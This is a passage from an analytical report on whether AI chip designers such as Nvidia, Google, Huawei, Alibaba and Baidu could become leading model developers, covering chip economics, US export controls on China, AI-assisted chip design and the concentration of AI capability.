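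The cost of a programme is uncertain too. NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers* reports that industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. That would halve every figure in the last column. But a developer has to pay again for each new generation and also write software. Some projects fail, as Huang pointed out. If a $1 billion programme has an even chance of producing a usable chip, a company using Huang's margins would need a successful chip to replace $14 billion of purchases to break even on average.

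Even if a developer had to replace $7 billion of chip purchases, that would be a small amount for the largest developers. It is less than 5% of what one generation of hardware for OpenAI's Ohio site could cost. Huang's argument is much stronger for a company that spends a few billion dollars a year on chips.

The calculation assumes that both chips cost the same to produce and do the same work. If the custom chip did 14% less work, that would cancel the whole saving at Huang's margins. A better chip can be worth far more than the saving on price, especially if electricity limits the data centre. Ho said efficiency was the main reason for designing Jalapeño. If Jalapeño really does 1.9 times as much work per watt on OpenAI's own models, a site with a fixed power supply could serve nearly twice as many users.

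### Whether Anthropic is an exception

In April 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth of TPUs and Trainium. This can't be literally true of TPUs, because Google uses so many itself, but it was a fair description of outside customers at the time. Anthropic had the largest public agreements for both chips, and OpenAI still relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia.

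Most of the evidence since then goes against him. Google has agreed to supply TPUs to Meta, another frontier developer, and Kurian says demand is coming from financial companies and other businesses as well as AI laboratories. Anthropic could easily buy more than the other hundred customers combined, but Google would be unlikely to set up sales through Oracle for a single customer. OpenAI has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Jalapeño appears to be competitive.

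However, the hyperscalers kept buying more from Nvidia over the same period, OpenAI agreed to use Nvidia's AI hardware almost exclusively in Ohio, and even Google is renting Nvidia's GPUs. These developers are adding other chips, but so far few are replacing any of their Nvidia chips. The shift to other chips is also strongest in running models rather than training them. Apart from Nvidia's GPUs, only TPUs and Trainium are known to have trained leading models, and Anthropic is the only large developer outside Google and Amazon known to have trained its best models on them.

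### Why Google became a central developer and Nvidia has not

Google passes all four tests of a central developer. It trains frontier models, gives DeepMind about as much computing power as any rival had at the end of 2025, and has a billion users for its Gemini app. It would also be hard to replace, because it builds Gemini into services such as Search that people already use. Designing the TPU helped Google afford this, but its researchers, data, users and the advertising revenue that funded the work did more to make it a leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier before they had designed any chips, and Amazon's and Microsoft's own models have not caught up even though both companies have designed chips for years.

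Companies can also buy help with a chip much more easily than with a frontier model. OpenAI could hire experienced chip engineers, pay Broadcom for the parts of the design it couldn't do, and have a foundry manufacture the chip. No company sells an equivalent service for models, and a large budget doesn't guarantee a leading model, as Meta and SpaceXAI have found.

An AI developer that designs a chip can also count on being its own customer. OpenAI can use every Jalapeño chip it gets even if no one else buys one, and it can keep buying from Nvidia if Jalapeño falls short. A chip designer that trains a frontier model, by contrast, has to find users for it, and most of the likely users already use models made by the companies that buy its chips.

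Google and Nvidia differ most clearly in how they allocate chips when supply is short. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, gives DeepMind first claim on them and accepts lower cloud sales because he considers its models "a foundation for everything we do". Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, often puts customers' orders ahead of his own researchers. Each company protects the business that earns most of its money. Google could start to behave more like Nvidia if selling TPUs became as profitable as Search. Nvidia would need to earn much more of its income from its models before it had the same reason to put them first.

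## China, export controls and companies that make both chips and models

Google can design its own chips and still rent Nvidia's when it runs short. Chinese companies have less choice, because the United States restricts which chips they can buy and, since November 2026, which chips they can rent abroad. These controls make designing chips more attractive, since a company with its own has something its rivals can't easily get. Those rivals will also pay more for the chips, so a designer that keeps them for itself gives up more revenue. Nvidia loses customers in China, which gives it more reason to increase demand elsewhere.

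### The remote-access rule and the bills before Congress

Exports of H100s to China have required a US licence since 2022. Chinese companies got around this partly by renting the chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

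The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them.

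At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 750 H100s would take more than eight months to match the compute used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, and over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for experiments and small models, but not for a frontier model.

Some operators already rent out more than the limit. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS now holds that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill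 to give it power over such rentals.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is particularly exposed because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that if Moonshot loses overseas access entirely, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart instead of the usual six months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so in that case Kimi K4 might not come out until about mid-2027. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now need until early 2027 or later.

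These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the rule is only part of the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already delayed GLM-5.5 by making it harder for other companies to train on their models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these safeguards will mostly slow smaller updates, which depend on post-training, while the loss of rented chips will mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

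Congress is close to adding stricter controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and would also target remote access. The Chip Security Act would require ways of tracking exported chips. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would send Chinese chip designers more customers, but the Match Act would make their chips harder to manufacture.

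### The case for selling to China and the case against

Nvidia now sells little directly to China. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. Its sales of less advanced chips to the region came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2% of its revenue.

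In April, Jensen Huang told Patel why he thinks Nvidia should sell more chips to China. He thinks export controls can't keep China's computing power below any dangerous level. China has enough electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and it has about half the world's AI researchers, who can compensate with better algorithms. He argues that if China will build powerful AI anyway, the United States can still influence whose chips it runs on. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's software produce open models that run best on Nvidia's chips. If they optimise for Huawei's chips instead, other countries that adopt their models will have a reason to buy from Huawei, and may be hard to win back. Huang would rely on talks with China to limit dangerous uses of AI. He would also keep Nvidia's newest chips for the United States.

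His worry about losing the market has a precedent. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under arms-export rules. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the restrictions. The former congressman sees the same thing starting with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

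Any extra computing power lets a developer train a better model and run more copies of it, so the case against selling chips to China doesn't depend on keeping the country below a threshold. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic gave American companies early access so they could fix them. Patel argued that this works only if American developers develop such models first. He also argued that Huang's point about electricity supports restricting sales, because if China has powered data centres waiting for chips, each chip Nvidia sells there adds to the country's computing power. Somala's *Ban the H20* extends the argument to weaker chips that are good only at running models. Developers now run models to produce training data for better ones, so these chips also help to advance AI.

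Patel doubted that chip sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia for long. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three companies, and China developed strong carmakers and phone makers while Tesla and Apple were selling there.

The evidence on chip quantity favours the critics. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has, but the research firm IDC counted only 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *對標輝達H20！百度崑崙芯首度展示全國產AI晶片M100* (2026). Patel put Huawei's 910C chip at a third to a half of an H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. Huawei's 2025 shipments would then equal about 270,000 to 410,000 H100s, while Epoch AI attributes 1.19 million H100 equivalents to Anthropic at the end of that year. Moonshot's expected delay also suggests that Chinese chips can't yet replace Nvidia's.

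Huang is more persuasive about the longer term, because Chinese companies are moving to domestic chips. But Beijing was already pushing them to switch, and more sales by Nvidia might only have slowed the change. The controls probably slow Chinese developers now and strengthen Chinese chip designers later. This trade-off is better for the United States if the most dangerous capabilities are only a few years away.

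### The House report and Nvidia's political role

While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it can't sell to China. But the loss of Chinese customers has already affected the rental market. Tom's Hardware relays a report that prices at some cloud companies have fallen by up to 40%, perhaps only temporarily. The article also suggests that Nvidia could make up for lost sales by encouraging companies to run open models on their own hardware.

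Politicians in Washington want more American open models for a different reason, which is that American companies are using Chinese ones. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives some of the report's figures. In August, 60% of American requests (measured in tokens) through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* (Yeni Şafak) reports that Cursor built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 and that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.

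The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also proposed a national programme to develop American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren finds the report vague about security risks but strongly supports building an American alternative.

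This gives Nvidia a political role as a model developer. It announced Nemotron 4 in Washington eleven days after the report came out, and two days before senators questioned Huang about the diversion of its chips to China. Congress wants to restrict what Nvidia sells, but it needs companies that will publish good American models, and few large companies do. Nvidia therefore has a reason to improve Nemotron even when customers already buy every chip it can supply.

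The proposed access to frontier models would be especially useful to Nvidia, which relied heavily on Chinese models as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But OpenAI and Anthropic will probably resist, because they would have to help train free competitors to their own products. Nvidia also may not win every customer that gives up Chinese models. Cursor, for example, told the committees it may phase them out, but SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, has its own Grok models.

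### Huawei's Ascend chips and Pangu models

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips and the closest Chinese counterpart to Nvidia. In July 2026 it published openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model it had trained on its own Ascend chips. The model has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and trained on about 34 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (18 × 10^9) × (34 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

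This is a little over half the training compute of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The training run shows that Ascend chips can train a large model, but the result isn't a leading one. Huawei doesn't compare it with other companies' models in its technical report and concedes a clear gap with the best ones on complex software engineering, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Use also appears modest. 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, counted 8,834 downloads in about two months on AtomGit, a Chinese site for sharing code and models, though people can also download the model from Hugging Face.

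Huawei faces the same choice as Nvidia between using its chips and selling them. Richard Yu, the executive in charge of Huawei's Pangu models, said at the launch of Pangu 2.0 in June that the model was no larger because Huawei had supplied so much computing power to other Chinese companies and kept very little, according to 經濟通's *《華為動向》華為發布開源盤古2.0模型，余承東：過去沒做好，將帶領團隊趕超* (2026). Yu admitted that Huawei had started early with Pangu and then handled it badly, and said he wanted to make it the best in the world.

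Huawei says the model has a more modest purpose, which is to show the industry how to use Ascend well (每日经济新闻's *华为：openPangu-2.0预训练、SFT代码和后训练RL代码正式开源* (2026)). In September it also released the training code. This helps some developers whose models compete with Pangu. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on Ascend systems, and Huawei probably gains more from a good DeepSeek model that runs on Ascend than from a slightly better Pangu.

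### Alibaba's T-Head chips and Qwen models

Alibaba is the strongest Chinese example of a company that makes both chips and models. Its T-Head unit designs the Zhenwu chips, and its Qwen models are among the best open-weight ones. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head chips and would train mainly on them in 2027 and 2028 (HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*).

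Qwen became a leading model family before this change. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Alibaba, like Moonshot, relies heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max three days before Wu's statement, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026), but it is unclear from his statement which chips trained it.

T-Head's next chip, the V900, should reach the market in early 2027. Alibaba says it is three times as powerful as its predecessor and the best in China, but Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the company gave no absolute figure for the chip's computing speed. Wu expects growth in cloud revenue to slow from 53% in the September quarter to 30–45% in the next fiscal year, when the US rule will affect Alibaba's services. This forecast suggests that T-Head can't immediately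 replace Nvidia.

Alibaba also sells Zhenwu chips and had more than 650 outside customers for them by September. It's less clear how many of those customers compete seriously with Qwen. Alibaba plans to list T-Head separately on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which might reassure rivals that want to buy T-Head's chips.

Alibaba's results show why selling computing power is tempting. In the September quarter, its cloud and computing division made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion), while the division with its AI laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because of the cost of running the Qwen app (Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026)). This comparison slightly understates what Qwen earns, because the cloud division also sells access to it.

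### Baidu's Kunlun chips and Ernie models

Baidu has designed chips for longer than Alibaba, but its models have fallen behind. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reports that Baidu's management conceded this in August by saying that Ernie would "return" to the top tier.

There is little evidence that Baidu trained its main Ernie models on its own chips. In January it still relied heavily on Nvidia and was adding Kunlun chips to run Ernie, according to Patria.cz's *Polovodičová divize čínské firmy Baidu chce na hongkongskou burzu*. In May Baidu acknowledged that Chinese chips trailed foreign ones for some complex training but were good enough for running models (ServerNews' *Никуда они не денутся* (2026)). Baidu's newest chip, the M100, is for running models. The M300, which is also meant for training, is due in 2027 (东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026)).

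Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, expected to earn more than half of its 2025 revenue from outside customers. It has delivered several clusters of at least 10,000 chips. 钛媒体's *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展* lists internet companies, banks, energy companies and manufacturers among the buyers. Some of the internet companies may compete with Baidu's Ernie models.

### Leading developers without a chip business

| Company | AI chips shipped in China in 2025 (IDC) | Training on its own chips | Position of its models |
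|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | openPangu-2.0-Pro | Behind the leaders |
| Alibaba | 265,000 | Next generation of Qwen, in progress | Among the leading open-weight models |
| Baidu | 116,000 | Little evidence for its main models | Outside the top tier |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | None | None | Among the leading open-weight models |

The company that ships the most chips doesn't have the best models, and three of the four leading developers in the table design no chips. In the comparison Nvidia published in June, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 both outscored Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on professional work. By November, Z.ai's GLM models made up more than 60% of open-weight model use on Databricks, an American data platform, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

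A shortage of chips helps explain why some Chinese developers publish their weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted their models, so open weights let companies with more chips run the models for them. Nvidia and Huawei, by contrast, publish models to create demand for their own chips.

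The Chinese cases don't yet show that designing chips leads to leadership in models. Alibaba leads in both because it also had a large cloud business, good researchers and access to Nvidia's chips. Export controls could change this, since Moonshot may have to wait for computing power while Alibaba decides how to use its own. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If a Qwen model trained entirely on Zhenwu chips then outperforms Kimi and GLM, it will be the first good evidence that having a chip business can determine which company leads in models, at least where developers can't buy the chips they want.

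## Whether AI-assisted chip design would shift the lead to chip designers

In China, chip designers may gain on other AI developers because export controls make chips hard to buy. AI could give chip designers an advantage everywhere. If AI gets good at designing chips, better AI will produce better chips, which will train better AI, and chip designers could become central to AI development even though they aren't now. AI already makes some circuits more than 10% smaller. But how fast chips improve depends in large part on factories, and AI that can design chips also makes it easier for AI developers to design their own.

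### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways AI could speed up its own progress. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI's capabilities caused by AI improving AI.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Source of delay | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|
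| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments, which run on existing chips | Companies with the best models and many chips |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Manufacturing the new chips | Also companies that design chips, make them or equip the factories |
| Chip production | Builds more factories and chips, with the help of robots | Construction | Also countries and companies with a large industrial base |

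The software loop could concentrate power in very few hands. The other two loops would probably spread it more widely, because they need resources that many more companies and countries have. Nvidia would matter most in the chip-technology loop, but it would share that position with TSMC and with ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

The software loop will probably start first, since researchers don't have to wait for new hardware. By the time AI can design a whole chip, one or two developers may already have much better AI than any chip designer.

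### From architecture to a trained model

Designing an advanced chip normally takes 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers first choose the architecture, which includes the chip's main parts and how data moves between them. They then describe the circuits in code, check that the code does what it should, and turn it into a physical layout. Finally, they send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

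OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows how long each step can take when a company moves fast. The dates below come mainly from Shan and colleagues.

| Step | Time for Jalapeño | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | About 7 months, from mid-2024 | Engineers, and knowledge of future models |
| Circuit design, checking and layout | About 9 months, to November 2025 | Checking |
| Making the first samples | About 6 months | The factory |
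| Testing, revision and mass production | About 19 months, with most output due at the end of 2027 | The factory, memory supply and software |

OpenAI attributes the nine-month design partly to its own models, and partly to Broadcom's expertise and close work between its hardware and software teams. Nobody has measured how much time AI saved. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that a company can tape out a chip in nine months and still be far from having a product. Even if AI had done everything before tape-out instantly, the whole project would have taken about 25 months instead of 41.

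Training a model on a new training chip would then take several more months. Jalapeño is for running models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Jalapeño could still speed up reinforcement learning.

A simple calculation shows how much faster design could help. If D is design time and F is the time for manufacture and deployment, the cycle takes

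T = D + F

Suppose AI cuts D from 24 months to 6 while F stays at 12. The cycle then falls from 36 months to 18. Even if D fell to zero, the cycle would still take 12 months, so AI-assisted design alone could make it at most three times as fast.

Chips would then contribute more to AI progress, but probably still less than algorithms. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin systems deliver 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the first Blackwell ones, or about 2.4 doublings. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would bring 7.8 doublings in 36 months and 3.9 in 18. If every new generation of chips were as big an improvement as Rubin, halving the cycle from 36 months to 18 would raise the chips' share of the doublings from 24% to 38%. This overstates the effect of faster chip design, because some of Rubin's gain comes from newer memory and manufacturing,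 and AI would presumably speed up algorithms too.

The calculation also assumes that each chip generation starts only after the previous one is finished, whereas Nvidia works on several at once and releases a new one about every year. Faster design would help Nvidia most by letting engineers decide later what a chip should do, when they know more about the models it will run. OpenAI made major changes to its Jalapeño chip up to the day it froze the circuit code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

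### Checking the design

A company can't fix a manufactured chip with a software update, and the masks that print a 2-nanometre design onto silicon cost more than $30 million. Engineers therefore check that a design works before anyone makes it, a step called verification. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. According to PC Gamer's *AI is Nvidia's best buddy when it comes to designing its GPUs*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, called it the "long pole" (the step that takes longest) in the path to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to be manufactured.

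Companies are getting worse at avoiding errors in their chips. Siemens EDA found that only 5% of respondents working on manufactured chips said their first version was good enough, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Chips have become more complex over the same period, so AI isn't necessarily to blame. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of respondents use AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated.

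If AI produces designs faster but with more errors, much of the time saved would be lost to revisions. One extra revision that takes six months, as long as Jalapeño's first samples did, would lengthen the 18-month cycle to 24 months and erase a third of the time AI had saved.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed use of AI in chip design. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memories. A bad arrangement makes the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes power. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in less than six hours.

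Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, challenged this in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, partly because Google had withheld most of the data needed to reproduce the results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that one of the two evaluations Markov relied on had tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. They said the testers hadn't trained it on other chips first, had given it a twentieth as many processes for collecting experience, and had used old manufacturing technologies. *Nature* had also investigated Google's paper and upheld it. Goldie and her colleagues pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

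Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised November 2025), using Google's own pre-trained model, newer technologies and about ten times as many collecting processes. They compared the model with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. The score combines wire length, density and congestion, and lower is better.

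| Test design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane processor, 7 nm | 0.761 in 55 hours | 0.750 in 11 hours |
| Ariane, scaled up fourfold | 0.707 in 189 hours | 0.693 in 10 hours |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 0.943 in 90 hours | 0.956 in 11 hours |

AlphaChip had the best score on MemPool, but it used eight GPUs and 576 processor threads, while simulated annealing used 80 threads and no GPUs. The score also did not predict the finished chip's speed and power well. A commercial tool often did better on the final measurements and took between about a minute and just over an hour.

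These tests show more reliably than Google's paper whether AlphaChip beats older methods in general, because others can repeat them. They can't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's chips with Google's private data. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU in 2020, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, so its engineers evidently find the tool useful. But the best alternatives already place blocks within hours, so even a perfect AlphaChip would hardly shorten the design cycle.

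### Smaller circuits and whole designs

Nvidia has clearer results on narrower tasks. Each time it moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuit elements, which used to take eight people about ten months. Dally says a program called NVCell now does this overnight on one GPU, with results that match or beat human designs. Another program, PrefixRL, designs circuits that add numbers. Its 64-bit adder takes 25% less area than one from standard tools, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

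General-purpose language models can now improve such circuits too. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had made Jalapeño's vector unit about 13% smaller and its matrix unit 10% smaller. One redesigned multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. If the two units covered half the chip, these changes would shrink the whole chip by about 6%.

OpenAI's models also improved parts of AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months. AMD's engineers had already optimised the starting design heavily. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture, which is good evidence that they work outside a test.

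OpenAI compared its models by asking them to make two small open-source processors run faster, and checked the results in 9,881 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both processors. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing code. But designing from requirements let them leave out features that the original had, and they could use up to 16 times its area, which is much more freedom than a real chip designer has.

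AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own, can also take a small chip from idea to layout. Krishna and colleagues gave their agents a description of TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing a language model's key-value cache. In 80 hours, the agents designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, wrote tests for it, found and fixed an error in one of its circuits, and fitted the design to a reprogrammable chip. In December 2025, the team's earlier system had designed only a simple processor, which took 12 hours.

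The result is impressive, but nobody has manufactured the accelerator. It would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres, less than 1% of the area of the largest AI chips. Because the team had few simulation servers, the agents could run the full test model only on texts of 64 tokens. Human review was still the main bottleneck. Huy Đức reports in *AI có thể rút ngắn 10 tháng làm việc của kỹ sư* that Dally would like simply to ask AI to design a new GPU but thinks Nvidia is very far from that.

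Agents may also change how engineers design chips. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) found that agents did especially well when they described a circuit in a more general language, had software translate the description into detailed code, and then refined that code. Human designers have been slow to adopt such translation software because they are used to other methods.

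### Code that runs on existing chips

AI can improve the code that runs on a chip without a wait for manufacturing. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI-written code for selected parts of its gpt-oss model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Its engineers also used AI to get three open-weight models running well on the Jalapeño chip within two months, although they hadn't planned to support those models.

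This threatens one of Nvidia's main advantages, the difficulty of moving CUDA code to other chips. If AI can do most of that work in weeks, a new chip needs far less software to be worth buying. Shan and colleagues say the protection Nvidia gets from CUDA is "potentially dead". That conclusion is premature for most companies, which don't have OpenAI's engineers or its unreleased models, but the models will become available to them.

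### Who captures the gain

Nvidia's best asset for AI-assisted design is its private data. It trained two internal language models on its own designs and code, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*. It also has engineers who know which errors past chips contained. Such experience still matters. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the success rate of first chip versions has fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including hyperscalers.

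OpenAI has better AI than chip designers do, and it can use its own models before anyone else. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI hasn't made clear whether it used ordinary versions of GPT for AMD. If it used stronger ones, AMD got them only because OpenAI chose to help, and OpenAI could refuse to help a chip designer that became a serious rival in AI models.

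For now OpenAI is trying to sell this ability widely. It is developing a model called GPT-Synopsys with Synopsys, whose design software much of the industry uses. ETN's *GPT-Synopsys ryhtyy piirisuunnittelijaksi* reports that the two companies will share the revenue and won't train the model on customers' designs. The product could give Nvidia's rivals much better tools, but OpenAI wouldn't get Nvidia's secrets through it. Nvidia could use it too, if it were willing to run its designs on computers operated by OpenAI, which now makes a competing chip.

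Cheaper design would also make custom chips worthwhile for more companies. Suppose a custom chip saves its owner $5,000 compared with buying a chip from a supplier. A company that spends $400 million on the design needs 80,000 chips to recover the cost. If AI cuts the design cost to $100 million, it needs only 20,000. Most of the companies that start designing chips would want TSMC to make them, so TSMC and the memory makers could charge more for their limited capacity. They might earn much of the money without having any influence over how AI models behave.

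AI-assisted design probably helps frontier developers more than it helps merchant chip designers. It makes Nvidia's chip-design expertise less scarce and increases the value of the best AI models, which Nvidia doesn't have. Nvidia also sells each new generation of chips to the developers it would have to overtake, so their models improve along with its chips.

Nvidia could still gain the lead through AI-assisted chip design if progress in algorithms slowed sharply and most improvement in AI came from chips. It would also need AI about as good as its customers' and would have to keep many of its best chips for itself. Google is better placed than Nvidia to benefit, because it already trains frontier models, uses AI to design its chips, and gives its own researchers first claim on those chips.

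## Effects on the concentration of AI capability

If a chip designer became a leading AI developer, AI capability could become more or less concentrated, depending on how many of its chips the company still sold. If it trained a frontier model and continued to sell most of its chips, it would add a competitor. If it kept most of them for itself, it could push several competitors out.

### Who could train, use and lose access to models

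| Outcome | Who can train frontier models | Who can use them | Who could lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers supply everyone | The few developers that can afford enough chips | Anyone those developers agree to serve | Users, if a developer refuses to serve them |
| A chip designer becomes a leading open-weight developer | The same developers, and perhaps the chip designer | Anyone who owns or rents enough hardware | Nobody loses a published model, but the chip designer can stop publishing new ones |
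| A chip designer keeps its chips for its own frontier models | The chip designer, and developers with other chips | Anyone the remaining developers agree to serve | Developers without other chips, and cloud companies that rent out its hardware |

The first outcome is closest to the present situation. Nvidia earns more when several developers compete for its chips. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) welcomed the shift from a year earlier, when one laboratory drove most of the construction of data centres, to "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". But even if Nvidia sells to everyone, few companies can pay for enough chips to train a frontier model.

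Open weights mainly affect who can use models. They also help weaker developers, which can start from a published model and do only the later training, as Cursor did with Kimi. But someone still has to own the hardware to run the models. Even at 4.5 bits per parameter, Nemotron 3 Ultra would fill about 310 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of an H100. A hospital could run it on a server or rent the capacity, but most individuals would depend on a cloud company.

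In the third outcome, many people might still have access to frontier models, since the chip designer would want customers. The main change would be that fewer developers would decide how the models behave and who may use them, leaving people with fewer alternatives.

### The effective number of developers

The effective number of developers is a measure of concentration that gives large developers more weight:

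effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one developer's share of the group's computing power. Five equal developers have 20% each, so the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the effective number is 5.

Suppose a chip designer joins them and keeps 30% of the computing power. The other five then have 14% each, and the number rises from 5 to 1 ÷ (0.09 + 5 × 0.0196), or 5.3. If the chip designer keeps 60%, the other five have 8% each and the number falls to 2.6. The number is highest, at 6, when all six have equal shares, and it drops below 5 once the chip designer has more than a third.

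The last column of the table shows the same calculation with Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, assuming that the chip designer's entry reduces each company's share by the same percentage.

| Chip designer's share | Effective number with five equal rivals | Effective number with the five actual developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
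| 7% | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 17% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

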